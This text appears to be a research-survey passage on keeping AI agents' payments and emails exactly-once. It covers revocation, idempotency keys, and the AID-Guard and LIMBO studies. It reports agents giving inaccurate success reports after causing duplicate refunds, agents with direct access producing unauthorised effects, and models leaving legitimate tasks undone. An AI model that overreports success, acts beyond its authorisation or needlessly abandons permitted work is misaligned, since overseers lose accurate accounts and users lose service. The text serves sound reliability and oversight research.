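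Some effects are also harder to undo than others. The shop may be able to ask Ruiz to return a payment, but as Zhou and Zhang point out, revoking access cannot recall information that a recipient already has. Withdrawing approval for an email containing customer data is therefore useful only before the data leaves the shop's control.

### Rejecting stale work and running it again

A long task may have started hours before its result reaches the final check. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) proposes a rule for handling that result, based on a database method called *optimistic concurrency control*. In this method, a program works from a snapshot of the data without locking it. Before saving the program's changes, the database checks whether any data the program relied on has changed and, if so, makes the program start again.

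In Salas's version, the agent submits a proposal that lists the policies and facts it relied on, along with the versions of its model, prompts and tools. A central service compares the list with the current state and returns one of these answers:

| Answer | When the service returns it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Everything relevant is current and the proposal passes verification | The service reserves the effect and puts it in an outbox |
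| Reject as stale | A relevant policy, fact or component has changed | The agent updates and runs the task again |
| Reject on verification | The proposal fails the current checks | The agent reworks it, or the service blocks it or refers it to someone else |
| Duplicate | The service has already decided on this effect | The agent receives the earlier decision |
| Unavailable | The service cannot decide | The agent waits |

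To run a task again, the agent discards the stale attempt and any unfinished work that depends on it. It loads the current policies, facts and tools, restarts from a trusted point and submits a new attempt. The new attempt gets its own identity, but the effect normally keeps the one it had before, which in the refund example lets the service recognise a payment it has already accepted.

The agent doesn't have to repeat work that the change did not affect. In one test, a new tax standard replaced the old one during a supplier's registration, and only the tax check ran again. In another, the service withdrew a model component that eight tasks relied on. It rejected their stale proposals, and each task then took effect once through a replacement, while eight unrelated tasks carried on. But the final check can only compare what the proposal lists. If the agent's developers forgot to list a policy,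 a change to it would go unnoticed unless the verification step happened to catch it.

When every action went through the service, 18 commands produced 18 effects. When Salas gave agents direct access to the outside system, eight more effects occurred that the service had not authorised. A separate program found all eight within about 130 milliseconds by comparing the service's records with the outside system's journal, but only after they had happened. The tests used recorded model outputs on one machine, and the journal was complete by design.

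As in AID-Guard, a later policy change does not undo a decision that Salas's service has already accepted. Cancelling that decision requires a new one, which the current policy might not allow.

### Knowing when revoked work has ended

Instead of withdrawing approval for one refund, the manager might revoke the agent's whole grant to handle complaints after the agent has delegated refunds to subagents, scheduled follow-ups and put messages in other companies' queues. She then needs to know when none of this work can cause another payment. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) calls this state *quiescence*.

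A message that another service accepted earlier can still trigger a refund after the agent's program has exited, its token has stopped working, and every task has acknowledged a request to cancel. These usual signs of success are therefore not enough. Deleting everything the agent touched would go too far, because a subagent may also be working for another manager whose grant is still valid.

Zhu and Wang's protocol works as follows:

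1. A central ledger retires the grant, so that nobody can issue new authority under it. They call this the *root cut*.
2. Each provider installs a fence and rejects any later request that relies on the retired grant.
3. Each provider accounts for the requests it accepted before its fence was in place.
4. The services match every message sent under the grant with exactly one final result, which may be acceptance, rejection at a fence or enforced expiry.
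5. Work that has a separate valid grant may continue, but only after the system has explicitly moved it to that grant.

The cut and the fences are separate because no single transaction covers the ledger and all the providers. A refund can still go through after the cut if it reaches the payment company before the fence does. That refund stands, and step 3 makes sure it appears in the record.

Step 4 prevents a subtler error, in which two true reports make it look as though no refund is pending. One service may report that it has nothing to send just before it sends a refund request, and another may report that it has received nothing just before the request arrives.

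The protocol ends in one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the evidence is complete and the retired grant cannot cause any further effect at the listed providers. "Not quiescent" means the system has found work still open or an effect that should not have happened. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting longer never changes either of the last two verdicts to "quiescent" without new evidence.

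Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 scripted cases. In the central comparison, a worker had already scheduled an action when the shutdown began:

| What the system did | Late action accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 of 2 |
| Cancelled it and made the root cut | 1 of 1 |
| Cancelled it, made the cut and installed a fence | 0 of 2 |

The fence also worked after a restart and against a process that had loaded its data before the cut. A separately written checker confirmed all 17 results and rejected 44 deliberately falsified records whose digests were still consistent. The "effects" were entries in a local database and the tests involved no real provider, so they support the protocol's logic but not its use with existing services.

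The verdict also depends on a complete list of the places where the agent's work could be, and on what each provider can report. *When Does Authorization End?* (2026) addresses the problem at a single provider, and Zhu and Wang would accept such a result as part of their evidence. If the payment company offers no fence, no reliable way to look up a request and no enforced expiry, the verdict for the manager's revoked grant stays "indeterminate", even if no further refund ever goes out.

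## Why a missing reply cannot always be resolved by checking

When the payment company doesn't answer, the shop can look up Ruiz's refund and send it again only if no payment appears. This works after some failures but causes a double payment after others, and the shop often can't tell which kind occurred.

### What may have happened to the request

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, distinguishes five hidden outcomes:

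| Hidden outcome | What it means for the refund | Right response if the provider has no idempotency keys |
|---|---|---|
| Never executed | The request died and will never pay | Send it again |
| Executed, reply lost | Ruiz has her $500 | Do nothing |
| Still in flight | Ruiz has nothing yet, but the payment is coming | Do not send it again |
| Partly executed | In a batch of four refunds, only two went through | Send the missing two |
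| Executed twice | The network delivered the request twice, and Ruiz has $1,000 | Too late to prevent it |

In Li's tests, a request that executes twice produces an ordinary success message, so nothing prompts the sender to check. The other four outcomes can all begin with the same timeout.

Li calls two outcomes *observation-equivalent* for a given response if both produce that response with the same probability and every lookup returns the same result until the effect becomes visible. If the payment went through but the reply was lost, an up-to-date lookup shows the payment, so the shop can rule out a dead request. If the request is still in flight, the shop can't distinguish it from a dead one until the payment goes through. Many lookups also lag behind the provider's real state, which hides the payment for longer.

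A reply of "not found" therefore fits three situations, for which Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, work out the number of effects that each choice produces:

| What the agent does | Never executed | Still in flight | Executed, but the lookup lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retries with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Waits or leaves the matter open | 0 | 1 | 1 |

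They turn this into a rule for when a retry is justified:

Justified(retry) = Protected(retry) ∨ for every w in W: Ended(w) ∧ NoEffect(w)

The symbol ∨ means "or", and W is the set of situations that fit what the agent has seen. The rule requires either that the provider guarantees this retry cannot cause a second effect, or that the original request has ended without an effect in every situation in W. A retry that breaks the rule can still turn out well by luck, as the first column shows for a different key.

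### Why every lookup procedure can fail

Li proves that no procedure based only on lookups can avoid this problem. Suppose the provider doesn't support keys and the refund request times out at time t₀. In world A the request will never pay, and in world B it is still in flight and will pay at t₀ + δ. Let λ be the lag of the lookup.

1. Suppose the shop has a procedure that always gets Ruiz paid in world A within some time T.
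2. The original request is dead in world A, so the procedure must send a second one, no later than t₀ + T.
3. In world B, no lookup shows the original payment before t₀ + δ + λ. Until then, the shop sees exactly what it would see in world A.
4. Take any delay δ longer than T + λ. The procedure reaches the moment for resending before the two worlds look different, so it sends the second request in world B as well.
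5. The second request pays, and so does the original. Ruiz receives $1,000.

The argument also covers procedures that make random choices, since the same random choices lead to the same actions in both worlds. Li's condition on δ is stricter than the proof needs, because the two worlds look alike at the moment of resending whenever T is less than δ + λ. A longer lag therefore makes the shop's position worse.

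With an up-to-date lookup, a typical case runs as follows:

| Time after the timeout | World A: never executed | World B: still in flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The shop stops waiting | The shop stops waiting |
| 10 s | The lookup finds nothing | The lookup finds nothing |
| 15 s | The shop retries and Ruiz gets $500 | The shop retries and Ruiz gets $500 |
| 90 s | Nothing more happens | The original request pays another $500 |

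Waiting two minutes before the lookup would have caught this payment, but would have missed one that took ten minutes. Unless the provider guarantees a maximum delay, a payment can take longer than any fixed wait.

Under the proof, the shop can still refuse to resend, but that leaves Ruiz unpaid in world A. It can also ask somebody who can see the provider's queue, or use a provider that can cancel a request in flight. Refusing is common enough to matter. Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, gave two models simulated tasks that asked for exactly one effect. When the first request had never executed, the models completed only 39 of 576 tasks and left the work undone in the rest. They completed all 576 once the instructions explained that "exactly one" referred to effects, not attempts, and set out a recovery procedure.

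### Why the same key solves the problem

Li's second proposition concerns a provider that acts on each idempotency key at most once, returns the original result when a request is repeated, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. With such a provider, resending a request with the same key until an acknowledgement arrives produces exactly one effect in all five cases. As in CapLease, the shared key lets at most one copy of the request pay, and at least one pays because the shop keeps sending until it receives confirmation.

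In the example above, the retry at 15 seconds pays Ruiz. When the original request comes up for processing at 90 seconds, the provider finds that it has already processed a request with the same key and moves no money, so the shop never needs to find out what had happened to the original request.

This works only if the first request carried the key, since adding a key only to the retry does not prevent the original from also taking effect. The provider must also meet several requirements.

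The provider must honour the key. Jena and colleagues warn in their draft standard that a client cannot assume this without knowing the provider. One of Li's simulated services accepts a key for posts to any of four social platforms but ignores it on three.

The key must also prevent a duplicate payment while the original request is still being processed. Retinraj describes a provider that checks keys only on arrival. When the original refund request arrives, the provider finds its key unused and queues it. The retry arrives with the same key before any refund has been paid, so it passes the check and the provider pays it. The provider then pays the original without checking the key again. To prevent this, the provider must either reserve the key when the first request arrives or check it again in the same step as the payment. Retinraj built the flaw into a simulated provider, so the example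 doesn't show how many real providers have it.

The provider must store the key for longer than any request or retry can take to arrive. Chargebee, a billing service, treats a repeated key as a replay for 30 minutes, compared with 24 hours for Stripe.

Resending a request must also be able to get Ruiz paid if the first attempt failed. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of its API saves the first response for each key, even a server error, and returns it to every retry. Resending under that key would not pay Ruiz twice, but it might never pay her at all. Version 2 instead tries to finish failed or partly failed work when it can.

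### Testing agents against a hidden ledger

Li built a benchmark called LIMBO to measure what agents do when replies go missing. It simulates six services for social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The tasks come from 12 templates, such as billing several customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance team. LIMBO interferes with one request in an episode, for example by executing it and discarding the reply, or executing it 90 seconds after it was sent. A hidden ledger records every effect, and the grader uses only that ledger and the final state of the services. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

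The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models, run in either a minimal program or one of three commercial or open-source agent programs. Each task normally ended with a request to perform every action exactly once.

| What happened to the request | Episodes with a duplicate, six frontier models |
|---|---|
| Executed, reply lost | 0.5% |
| Executed, but the service returned a server error | 8% |
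| Still in flight (late commit) | 56% |
| Delivered twice | 74% |

The frontier models handled lost replies well because they usually checked whether the action had gone through before resending. Two weaker models caused duplicates in 18% of those episodes. Under late commits, where the original action takes effect only after the check, the same habit led to duplicates. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 published an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, found nothing and published again, and then the original post appeared. GPT-6 Astra faced the same situation and avoided the duplicate by asking the on-call operator for help. Astra had the lowest duplicate rate under late commits, at 25%.

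The agents' behaviour is consistent with their being unable to tell whether a timed-out request had executed. Li compared pairs of episodes that differed only in whether it had. The agent took the same first action after the timeout in 87% of these pairs. Agreement was no higher between two runs of an identical episode, at 82%.

LIMBO deliberately causes these faults, as Xu and colleagues did in their tests of repeated requests, so its rates don't show how often duplicates occur in ordinary use. It also uses only 12 templates, which makes its results less certain than the number of episodes suggests. The 95% interval for Astra's 25% runs from 13% to 42%. Li registered the main hypotheses and analyses in advance but added several parts later, including the experiments with keys on every service and with longer waits, so the results of those parts are exploratory.

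### Whether the model or the provider matters more

Li then asked how much of the variation in duplicates came from the model and how much came from the provider's *contract*, meaning whether the provider accepts keys and how quickly its lookups show new effects. A *Shapley decomposition* divides a statistical model's explanatory power among its factors by averaging what each factor adds when the factors are added to the model in different orders.

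| Share of the explained variation | Faults an immediate lookup can resolve | Faults it cannot resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Provider's contract | 30% | 81% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% |

Lost replies belong in the first column, and late commits and double deliveries belong in the second. Li's preregistered analysis combined all the faults and attributed only 9% to the model, which hides how much a careful model helps with lost replies. The model's 53% share of the first column also depends on which models were tested. It fell to 39% in a separate experiment with only frontier models, because those models behaved more alike. The program around the model accounted for 3% or less in either column.

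The experiment that changed the contract is better evidence than these shares, which describe a statistical fit. In the standard version of LIMBO, only billing and one social platform accept keys. Li tested four models on a version that differed only in accepting a key on every request that could cause a duplicate. Agents attached keys in 98% of the episodes with faults. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% under late commits and from 74% to 7% under double delivery.

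The remaining duplicates came from inconsistent use of keys. Under late commits, agents retried a request with its original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those retries produced a duplicate. Twice the agent invented a new key for the retry, and both retries produced duplicates. *FinalityBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle payments with delayed or conflicting outcomes, found the same pattern. Policies that reused the original reference never caused a duplicate charge, while policies that created a new key caused one whenever the original payment went through after all.

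A small change of wording can make a model choose the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key for a timed-out request along with an invalid one. Luna recovered with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when they called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when they called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger models chose correctly every time.

The authorisation layer should therefore choose the key, as it does in CapLease. The formula for the key also matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) uses a key that depends on the agent's identity and the current time period. Retries of one call share a key, but the key can change if another agent takes over the refund or the same agent makes a new call later.

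### When a lookup misleads

For requests that can cause duplicates, Li compared services by the kind of lookup they offered. The rates below are for frontier models and cover lost replies, misleading errors, late commits and partly executed batches.

| Lookup available | Duplicate rate |
|---|---|
| Up to date | 28% |
| Lagging | 31% |
| None | 13% |

Agents nearly always used a lookup when one existed, and they trusted an empty result. Without a lookup, they asked the operator in 87% of cases. The simulated operator could inspect what had happened and answered truthfully after 15 minutes. Having no lookup therefore helped because it led agents to ask the operator, a better source that a small shop might not have. The 13% also comes from a single social platform.

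An up-to-date lookup is still very useful when the request has already executed. After a lost reply, agents that checked before resending caused duplicates in 0.8% of episodes when the lookup was up to date and in 13.4% when it lagged.

An agent that waits before checking can still cause a duplicate if the original action commits late and the lookup lags. In LIMBO, a sent email can take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. If the email goes out 90 seconds after the agent requests it, it may not appear until 210 seconds after the request. An agent that gets a timeout and then waits two minutes may still find the folder empty and send the email again. Under late commits, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using lagging lookups and had counted the documented lag from the error instead of from when the email went out,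 which they did not know.

Checking again immediately doesn't help because, as *FinalityBench* points out, reading the same out-of-date copy at the same moment gives the same answer. Its safer policy consulted the provider's authoritative record instead. But even a perfect record of current payments cannot show a payment that has not happened yet. When Li let a protective program called the *guard* see the true current state, exactly-once success under late commits was only 54%.

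Without that privileged view, the guard makes the ordinary lookup before it lets an agent repeat a request. It also attaches keys where it can, blocks repeats that it cannot check and warns the agent about unknown outcomes. It helped the weakest model in that experiment considerably, but under late commits it raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate from 50% to 71%. Once Sol was told that the guard would check before any retry, it asked the operator in 3% of cases instead of 12%.

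Checking first is still much better than resending blindly. Mansoor and colleagues tested a similar wrapper with one model on two simulated tasks. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other, though each figure comes from only 25 runs. Programs that resend automatically, without telling the model, are especially risky. In LIMBO, they reduced exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, because every lost reply led to a duplicate before the model could check.

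### The price of waiting

If a provider guarantees that no request stays in flight longer than some time Δ, the shop can wait for Δ plus the lookup's lag after sending the request, and then check. An empty result is then conclusive. Li notes that few providers document such a limit, and none of LIMBO's services do.

Li tested waits based on an assumed limit. In one set of episodes, every late request executed after 90 seconds. In the other, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, with a median of about six minutes. The table shows the share of episodes in which the task succeeded without a duplicate and, for the set with varying delays, the average simulated time per episode.

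| Method | Fixed delay | Varying delays | Average time, varying delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 15 minutes | Not tested | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every service | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys and the guard | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

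With the fixed delay, waiting worked better than using keys. A two-minute wait was enough for 99% success, whereas some agents still failed to use their keys consistently. A short limit on the delay is therefore a good remedy if the provider guarantees it.

With varying delays, an assumed limit of one hour was long enough in only 82% of episodes, and in the others every retry produced a duplicate. The simulated delays ended at two hours, so a two-hour wait would have been long enough in every episode, but a real shop wouldn't know the maximum delay. It might wait a day before repeating a refund, but an agent handling an urgent deployment could not. Neither could treat the wait as proof that a retry was safe without a guarantee from the provider.

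### Why an agent's report of success is not evidence

In LIMBO's main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained a duplicate. The agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. A manager reading those reports would have had no reason to look for a second payment.

An agent can correctly describe everything it saw and still be wrong about what happened at the provider, so these agents may not have been hiding anything. In the LinkedIn case, Claude Opus 5.5 had seen one failed attempt and one successful one, and it reported the task as completed.

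The agents weren't noticeably more careful when mistakes were permanent. After an ambiguous error, they repeated irreversible actions, such as sending an email, without checking in 9.6% of episodes, compared with 6.3% for reversible ones. That difference could be due to chance. The instructions had a clearer effect. When Li removed the sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a lookup could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late commits.

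Checking only for the desired result also misses duplicates. In 12 recorded runs, a check for the requested invoice had found 10 successes. Retinraj re-examined the runs, counting all the effects, and found only eight. For the same reason, the shop can't resolve Ruiz's refund by confirming that she has received $500. It has to account for every request that could have paid her, including any still in progress.

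## Recovering from an unknown outcome without a second effect

As Li proved, an empty lookup can't show whether Ruiz's refund is still on its way. AID-Guard therefore requires stronger evidence before it frees the reservation or lets anyone send a replacement.

### From a lost reply to a closed record

In the protocol that Tong and colleagues designed, the recovery of the refund would run like this:

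1. AID-Guard marks the outcome as uncertain. The reservation stays charged, so nobody can obtain new authority to pay Ruiz.
2. It looks up the original request at the provider. If the provider confirms a payment, AID-Guard attaches the result to the original approval and closes the record.
3. If the provider confirms no payment, AID-Guard asks for a *no-effect certificate*, a signed finding that this request has not paid. The certificate must name the exact provider and request, carry a signature from a key registered for that job, and still be in date.
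4. When AID-Guard accepts the certificate, it puts the delivery fence in place. From then on the original request can't pay, however late it arrives.
5. In one database transaction, AID-Guard uses up the certificate and either releases the reservation or passes it to a single successor.

With an outside provider, the fence depends on a cancellation that the provider enforces, and the certificate must be based on that cancellation. AID-Guard also saves the fence in its own database before it releases or transfers anything.

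If AID-Guard releases the reservation, the manager's approval has one unused refund again. If it transfers the reservation, the successor carries the same request, a $500 refund to the same customer, under a new transaction and capability. The original closes permanently as a request that had no effect. Database rules prevent two workers from each creating a successor, and prevent one worker from releasing a reservation while another is transferring it.

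If the provider still honours the original idempotency key, the shop can resend the original request under that key and doesn't need a successor. A successor is useful once the provider has cancelled the original, because resending a cancelled request only returns confirmation that it was cancelled.

### Why the provider has to do the cancelling

The shop can easily stop its own software from retrying. That does nothing about a copy of the request that has already left.

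| Time | The shop cancels only its own retry | The provider cancels the original request |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The request joins the provider's queue | The request joins the provider's queue |
| 10:01 | The shop stops waiting | The shop stops waiting |
| 10:02 | The shop deletes the request from its outbox and frees the reservation | The provider cancels the request, and AID-Guard saves the fence |
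| 10:03 | A replacement pays Ruiz $500 | The successor pays Ruiz $500 |
| 10:05 | The original request pays another $500 | The provider rejects the original request |

If the original request had gone through at 10:01, the provider would have refused to cancel it and reported the payment. AID-Guard would then have closed the record without creating a successor. This works only if the provider handles the payment and the cancellation one at a time, so that whichever comes first makes the other fail.

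Software that coordinates an agent's recovery likewise can't promise to cancel a request that a remote service has accepted unless the service offers a way to do so, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*.

### What the provider has to offer

AID-Guard supports two kinds of provider. With an *atomic* provider, the effect and the authorisation records share one database transaction. The shop's store credit could work this way if the credit balances were in the same database as the approvals. Adding $500 to Ruiz's balance and marking the approval as used would then either both happen or both fail. If a worker lost the reply, the database would still show which had occurred.

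A payment provider keeps its own records, so it would have to meet what Tong and colleagues call the *controlled-idempotent* contract. AID-Guard first saves the exact request and the attempt to send it. The provider must return the saved result if the exact request is repeated, and refuse a reused key if the contents have changed. AID-Guard can also look up the final result without resending the request.

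To release or replace a request at a separate provider, AID-Guard needs four things from it:

| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A stable identity for the request, tied to its exact contents | The shop may look up or cancel a different request |
| A cancellation that the provider puts in order with the payment, so that only one can win | The provider may confirm the cancellation and still pay |
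| An authoritative lookup that distinguishes a payment from a cancelled request | The shop can't tell whether the cancellation came in time |
| Storage of the final state for as long as recovery may take | A late copy of the request may look new and pay |

The identity can be hard to obtain. An email service may need an email's ID to cancel it, but the ID normally comes in the reply, which the shop has lost. Resend's *Idempotency Keys* explains that repeating a request under the same idempotency key returns the original response, including the email's ID, without sending another email. The shop can then use that ID to cancel a scheduled email. If the first request never arrived, the repeat schedules the email, and the shop can cancel that one.

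### Why one reservation can't pay twice

Let r be a reservation and E(r) the set of lasting effects that count against it. If a successor inherits r, its effects count too. Tong and colleagues claim that, for the providers they support:

|E(r)| ≤ 1

Two further statements describe a transaction t for which AID-Guard has accepted a no-effect recovery:

Recovery(t) ⇒ |E_dir(t)| = 0

Recovery(t) ⇒ Release(t) ⊕ OneSuccessor(t)

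E_dir(t) is the set of effects that t itself caused, and ⊕ means exactly one of the two options happens. In words, a request that AID-Guard has abandoned has itself caused no effects, and its reservation either returns to the approval or moves to one successor.

The proof takes the possible histories in turn:

- **The provider is atomic.** The payment and the spent reservation enter the database together. If the transaction fails, neither does.
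- **The provider is separate, and AID-Guard keeps the original request.** Every repeat carries the same key and contents, so the provider pays once at most.
- **The provider is separate, and the payment comes before the fence.** AID-Guard finds the payment and rejects the certificate. Without a certificate it can neither release the reservation nor create a successor, so the original payment is the only one.
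- **The provider is separate, and the fence comes before the payment.** The original request can no longer pay. If AID-Guard releases r, then E(r) stays empty. If it creates a successor, the successor can pay once, and that payment is the only one in E(r).

This enforces the manager's limit, because a use returns to her approval only if its reservation has not led to a refund and never will. Each approved use therefore leads to at most one refund.

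The argument relies on six assumptions:

- Every route to the payment runs through the guarded adapter or an equivalent check.
- No attacker controls the trusted components or their keys.
- AID-Guard puts requests into the right standard form, and its tool descriptions, source checks and policies are correct.
- The database puts simultaneous operations into one consistent order, and AID-Guard refuses to act when it can't trust the clock.
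- AID-Guard sends the exact approved request, and the provider enforces any condition on facts that may change.
- The provider keeps to the atomic or the controlled-idempotent contract, and nobody has stolen the keys that certify its results.

The guarantee also lasts only as long as the provider keeps the records that recovery needs.

Preventing a second refund depends mostly on the assumption about the provider. If a payment company can cancel a request and still pay it, nothing in AID-Guard's database can stop the duplicate. The protocol still gives the shop a precise list of requirements for a provider, and it ensures that the shop's own software uses the provider's protection correctly.

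Tong and colleagues offer a proof sketch, which they have not checked by machine. They also used a program to explore a simplified model, with one reservation and at most one successor, for up to eight steps. The program covered 312 states and 7,192 transitions, including retries, crashes, releases and transfers. It found no state in which the provider had paid while AID-Guard held permission based on a finding of no effect. The search was exhaustive within these limits, but it could not reveal a fault that needs several approvals or a longer history. In separate tests, they crashed the working software just before and just after it saved its state at six points, and each time the software either kept the whole change or undid it.

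### Why an ordinary card refund lacks the fence

The $500 refund is a difficult case for this protocol. According to Stripe's *Cancel a refund*, a shop can cancel a refund through the API (the interface for programs) only while Stripe is waiting for the customer to act. That happens only with certain payment methods, for example when Stripe has to ask the customer for bank details. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* adds that some card refunds can be cancelled for a short time, but only by hand in Stripe's Dashboard.

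An authorisation layer therefore can't rely on a fence for an ordinary card refund. It can still repeat the refund request under the original key for 24 hours without risking a duplicate. It should not release the reservation or send a replacement under a new key, because it has no way to stop the original request. Tong and colleagues allow for such partial support by letting an adapter submit requests as usual while release and replacement stay disabled.

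Stripe also doesn't let a shop refund more than the original charge, which happens to block some duplicate refunds. If Ruiz paid $500 for her order, a second $500 refund would fail, but if she paid $1,200, both refunds could go through.

The customer's bank can also return the money from a successful refund, which may take up to 30 days, and Stripe then expects the shop to find another way to pay the customer. By then AID-Guard would presumably have closed the record and used up the approval, so the manager would have to approve a new payment. With bank debits, the customer's bank may refund a disputed payment while the shop is also refunding it, so Ruiz could receive two credits even though the shop sent only one. No rule about the shop's reservations can prevent that, because the bank acts on its own authority.

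### When nobody can establish what happened

AID-Guard can still submit a request to a provider that offers neither an atomic commit nor reliable handling of repeated requests. But if the reply is lost, AID-Guard sends no retry and creates no successor. The refund stays uncertain and the use stays charged until an authenticated operator or a provider-specific procedure establishes the outcome.

If a payment is still unresolved after the 24-hour retry window, Stripe similarly advises developers to retrieve the relevant object, inspect the request in the Dashboard and check the notifications Stripe sends when something changes. If the outcome is still unknown, they should contact support before repeating the operation. Stripe also recommends attaching the shop's own identifier to each new object. If the shop first learns of a payment from a notification, it can then use the identifier to find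 the right approval.

Other designs from 2026 adopt the same rule:

- *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) keeps a reservation until there is proof either that the action used it or that the transaction ended without an effect. A timeout or a missing receipt can't release it.
- *Agent libOS* (2026) blocks automatic repeats after an unknown outcome until a registered reconciliation procedure supplies enough evidence.
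- Schrock (2026), in *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects*, a draft for internet standards, requires the software to save a record before any part of the request leaves. If the software restarts and finds that record without a final result, it must treat the outcome as unknown, even though it may never have sent the request.

Schrock's rule can delay a refund even when no provider ever received the request, but it removes the need to guess whether the crash came just before or just after sending.

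Unresolved outcomes cause more problems when several agents share a limit. Zhou and Zhang point out that releasing the allowance for an unresolved purchase may permit an extra purchase, while holding it indefinitely may block useful work. The shop can tolerate this for a single refund, but a shop with a thousand refunds a day and an unreliable provider would need staff to work through the unresolved ones.

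One unresolved request need not stop the whole task. Zhu, Chen and colleagues built a controller that tracks every situation compatible with the evidence so far. It rejects any action that could break a rule in even the least likely of those situations. In the shop, the agent could still update the complaint file, but it could not send Ruiz a message that depended on the refund having arrived. The controller can also pass the case to a person, which the study doesn't count as completing the task.

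Their planner looks several steps ahead to decide whether to check, wait, retry or continue with other work. Once the controller had excluded the dangerous actions, the planner and three simpler strategies each completed 28 of 37 simulated cases with evidence that the result was safe, so planning ahead brought no extra completions.

Advice made a larger difference when language models chose the actions. The researchers gave two locally run models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, 29 cases each. The models safely completed 9 of the 58 runs with the evidence alone, and 30 when they also received the planner's recommended next step. Zhu and colleagues did not test advice from simple rules, and acknowledge that it might have helped as much. The controller also had a complete list of the ways each simulated service might behave, including possible delays, and a shop would rarely know that much about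 a payment company.

An attempt to undo an effect can also have an unknown outcome. If the shop tries to reverse a duplicate refund and that request times out too, the shop has to find out whether the reversal went through.

### Tests with Stripe and Resend

Tong and colleagues first tested recovery with a provider they had built. Four complete runs covered an ordinary payment, a reply lost after payment, a release and a transfer to a successor. In the run with the lost reply, AID-Guard recovered the original result and the provider acted only once. In the release and transfer runs, the fence held and the original request had no effect.

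They also used Stripe's test mode, which moves no real money, and Resend's scheduled emails. The Stripe tests used a *PaymentIntent*, an object that a shop creates to collect a customer's payment. Unlike most refunds, a PaymentIntent can usually be cancelled through the API before the payment goes through. According to Stripe's *Cancel a PaymentIntent*, any later operation on the cancelled object fails.

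| Test | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe, requests under the provider contract | 210 | Every run matched the outcome predicted in advance |
| Stripe, recovery after cancellation | 30 | Stripe rejected the cancelled original each time and accepted one successor |
| Stripe, payment and cancellation sent at the same time | 30 | The cancellation won every time and no charge occurred |
| Stripe, crash after cancellation | 10 | AID-Guard waited for a lookup before it allowed one successor |
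| Resend, recovery after cancellation | 10 | Resend delivered one replacement each time and no duplicate |

The 210 runs comprised 30 each of valid requests, exact repeats, repeats with changed contents, duplicate deliveries, transfers, lookups and attempts to get past AID-Guard without a credential. Stripe's records contained one PaymentIntent for every run that should have produced one, and none for the attempted bypasses. In the transfer runs, AID-Guard stopped the original request before it reached Stripe, so those runs did not test the fence. The 30 separate recoveries did test it, because the original PaymentIntent already existed.

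The races come closest to testing the difficult case, in which a payment is still being processed. Tong and colleagues sent the instructions to pay and to cancel at the same moment, and the two overlapped in all 30 runs. Stripe never both cancelled and charged, which is the result that matters for safety. But the payment never succeeded, so the tests did not show what happens when a cancellation arrives just too late, and 30 identical results suggest that they covered only a narrow range of timings. Tong and colleagues say that other trials cover successful payments, but in those trials no cancellation competed with the payment. Even if the 30 races were a fair sample, they would be compatible with a failure rate of almost one in ten.

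In the crash tests, the software stopped after Stripe had cancelled the original but before AID-Guard had saved the fence. On restarting, AID-Guard could not assume that the cancellation had worked, so it refused to create a successor until a lookup at Stripe confirmed that the original had been cancelled.

The recovery and race tests with Stripe and the tests with Resend covered only the provider's side of the protocol. AID-Guard transfers a reservation in its own database, and Tong and colleagues tested that transfer mainly with their own provider. There is reasonably good evidence for each half, but less evidence that the two work together with a real payment company.

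Resend keeps idempotency keys for 24 hours, and Tong and colleagues treat the fence as lasting no longer than that. If a copy of the original request arrives later, Resend could treat it as a new email. According to Resend's *Schedule Email*, a shop can schedule emails up to 30 days ahead, so an email may still be waiting long after its key has expired. To replace such an email, the shop has to cancel the original and make sure that no copy of the original request can arrive after the 24 hours.

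Recovery was slow in the prototype. AID-Guard took an average of 10.0 seconds to recover from a lost reply and 14.5 seconds to complete a certified no-effect recovery, over 30 runs of each. These times come from one computer with a local provider, and they exclude the time a real request might spend in a queue and the hours an operator might wait for a support desk to answer.

### What happened without each protection

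Tong and colleagues also removed AID-Guard's protections one at a time to find out which of them the results depended on.

| Protection removed | What happened | Did the provider's own controls help? |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the exact request at commit | Replaced requests and changes of scope took effect | No |
| Continuous check of who is acting | An action took effect under a substituted user or session | No |
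| Link between the outcome and the approval | AID-Guard accepted false evidence of an outcome | No |
| Single use of an approval | No extra effect | Yes, the provider recognised the repeat |
| Delivery fence | No extra effect | Yes, the provider still blocked the cancelled request |

The three failures are clear evidence that AID-Guard needs those checks.

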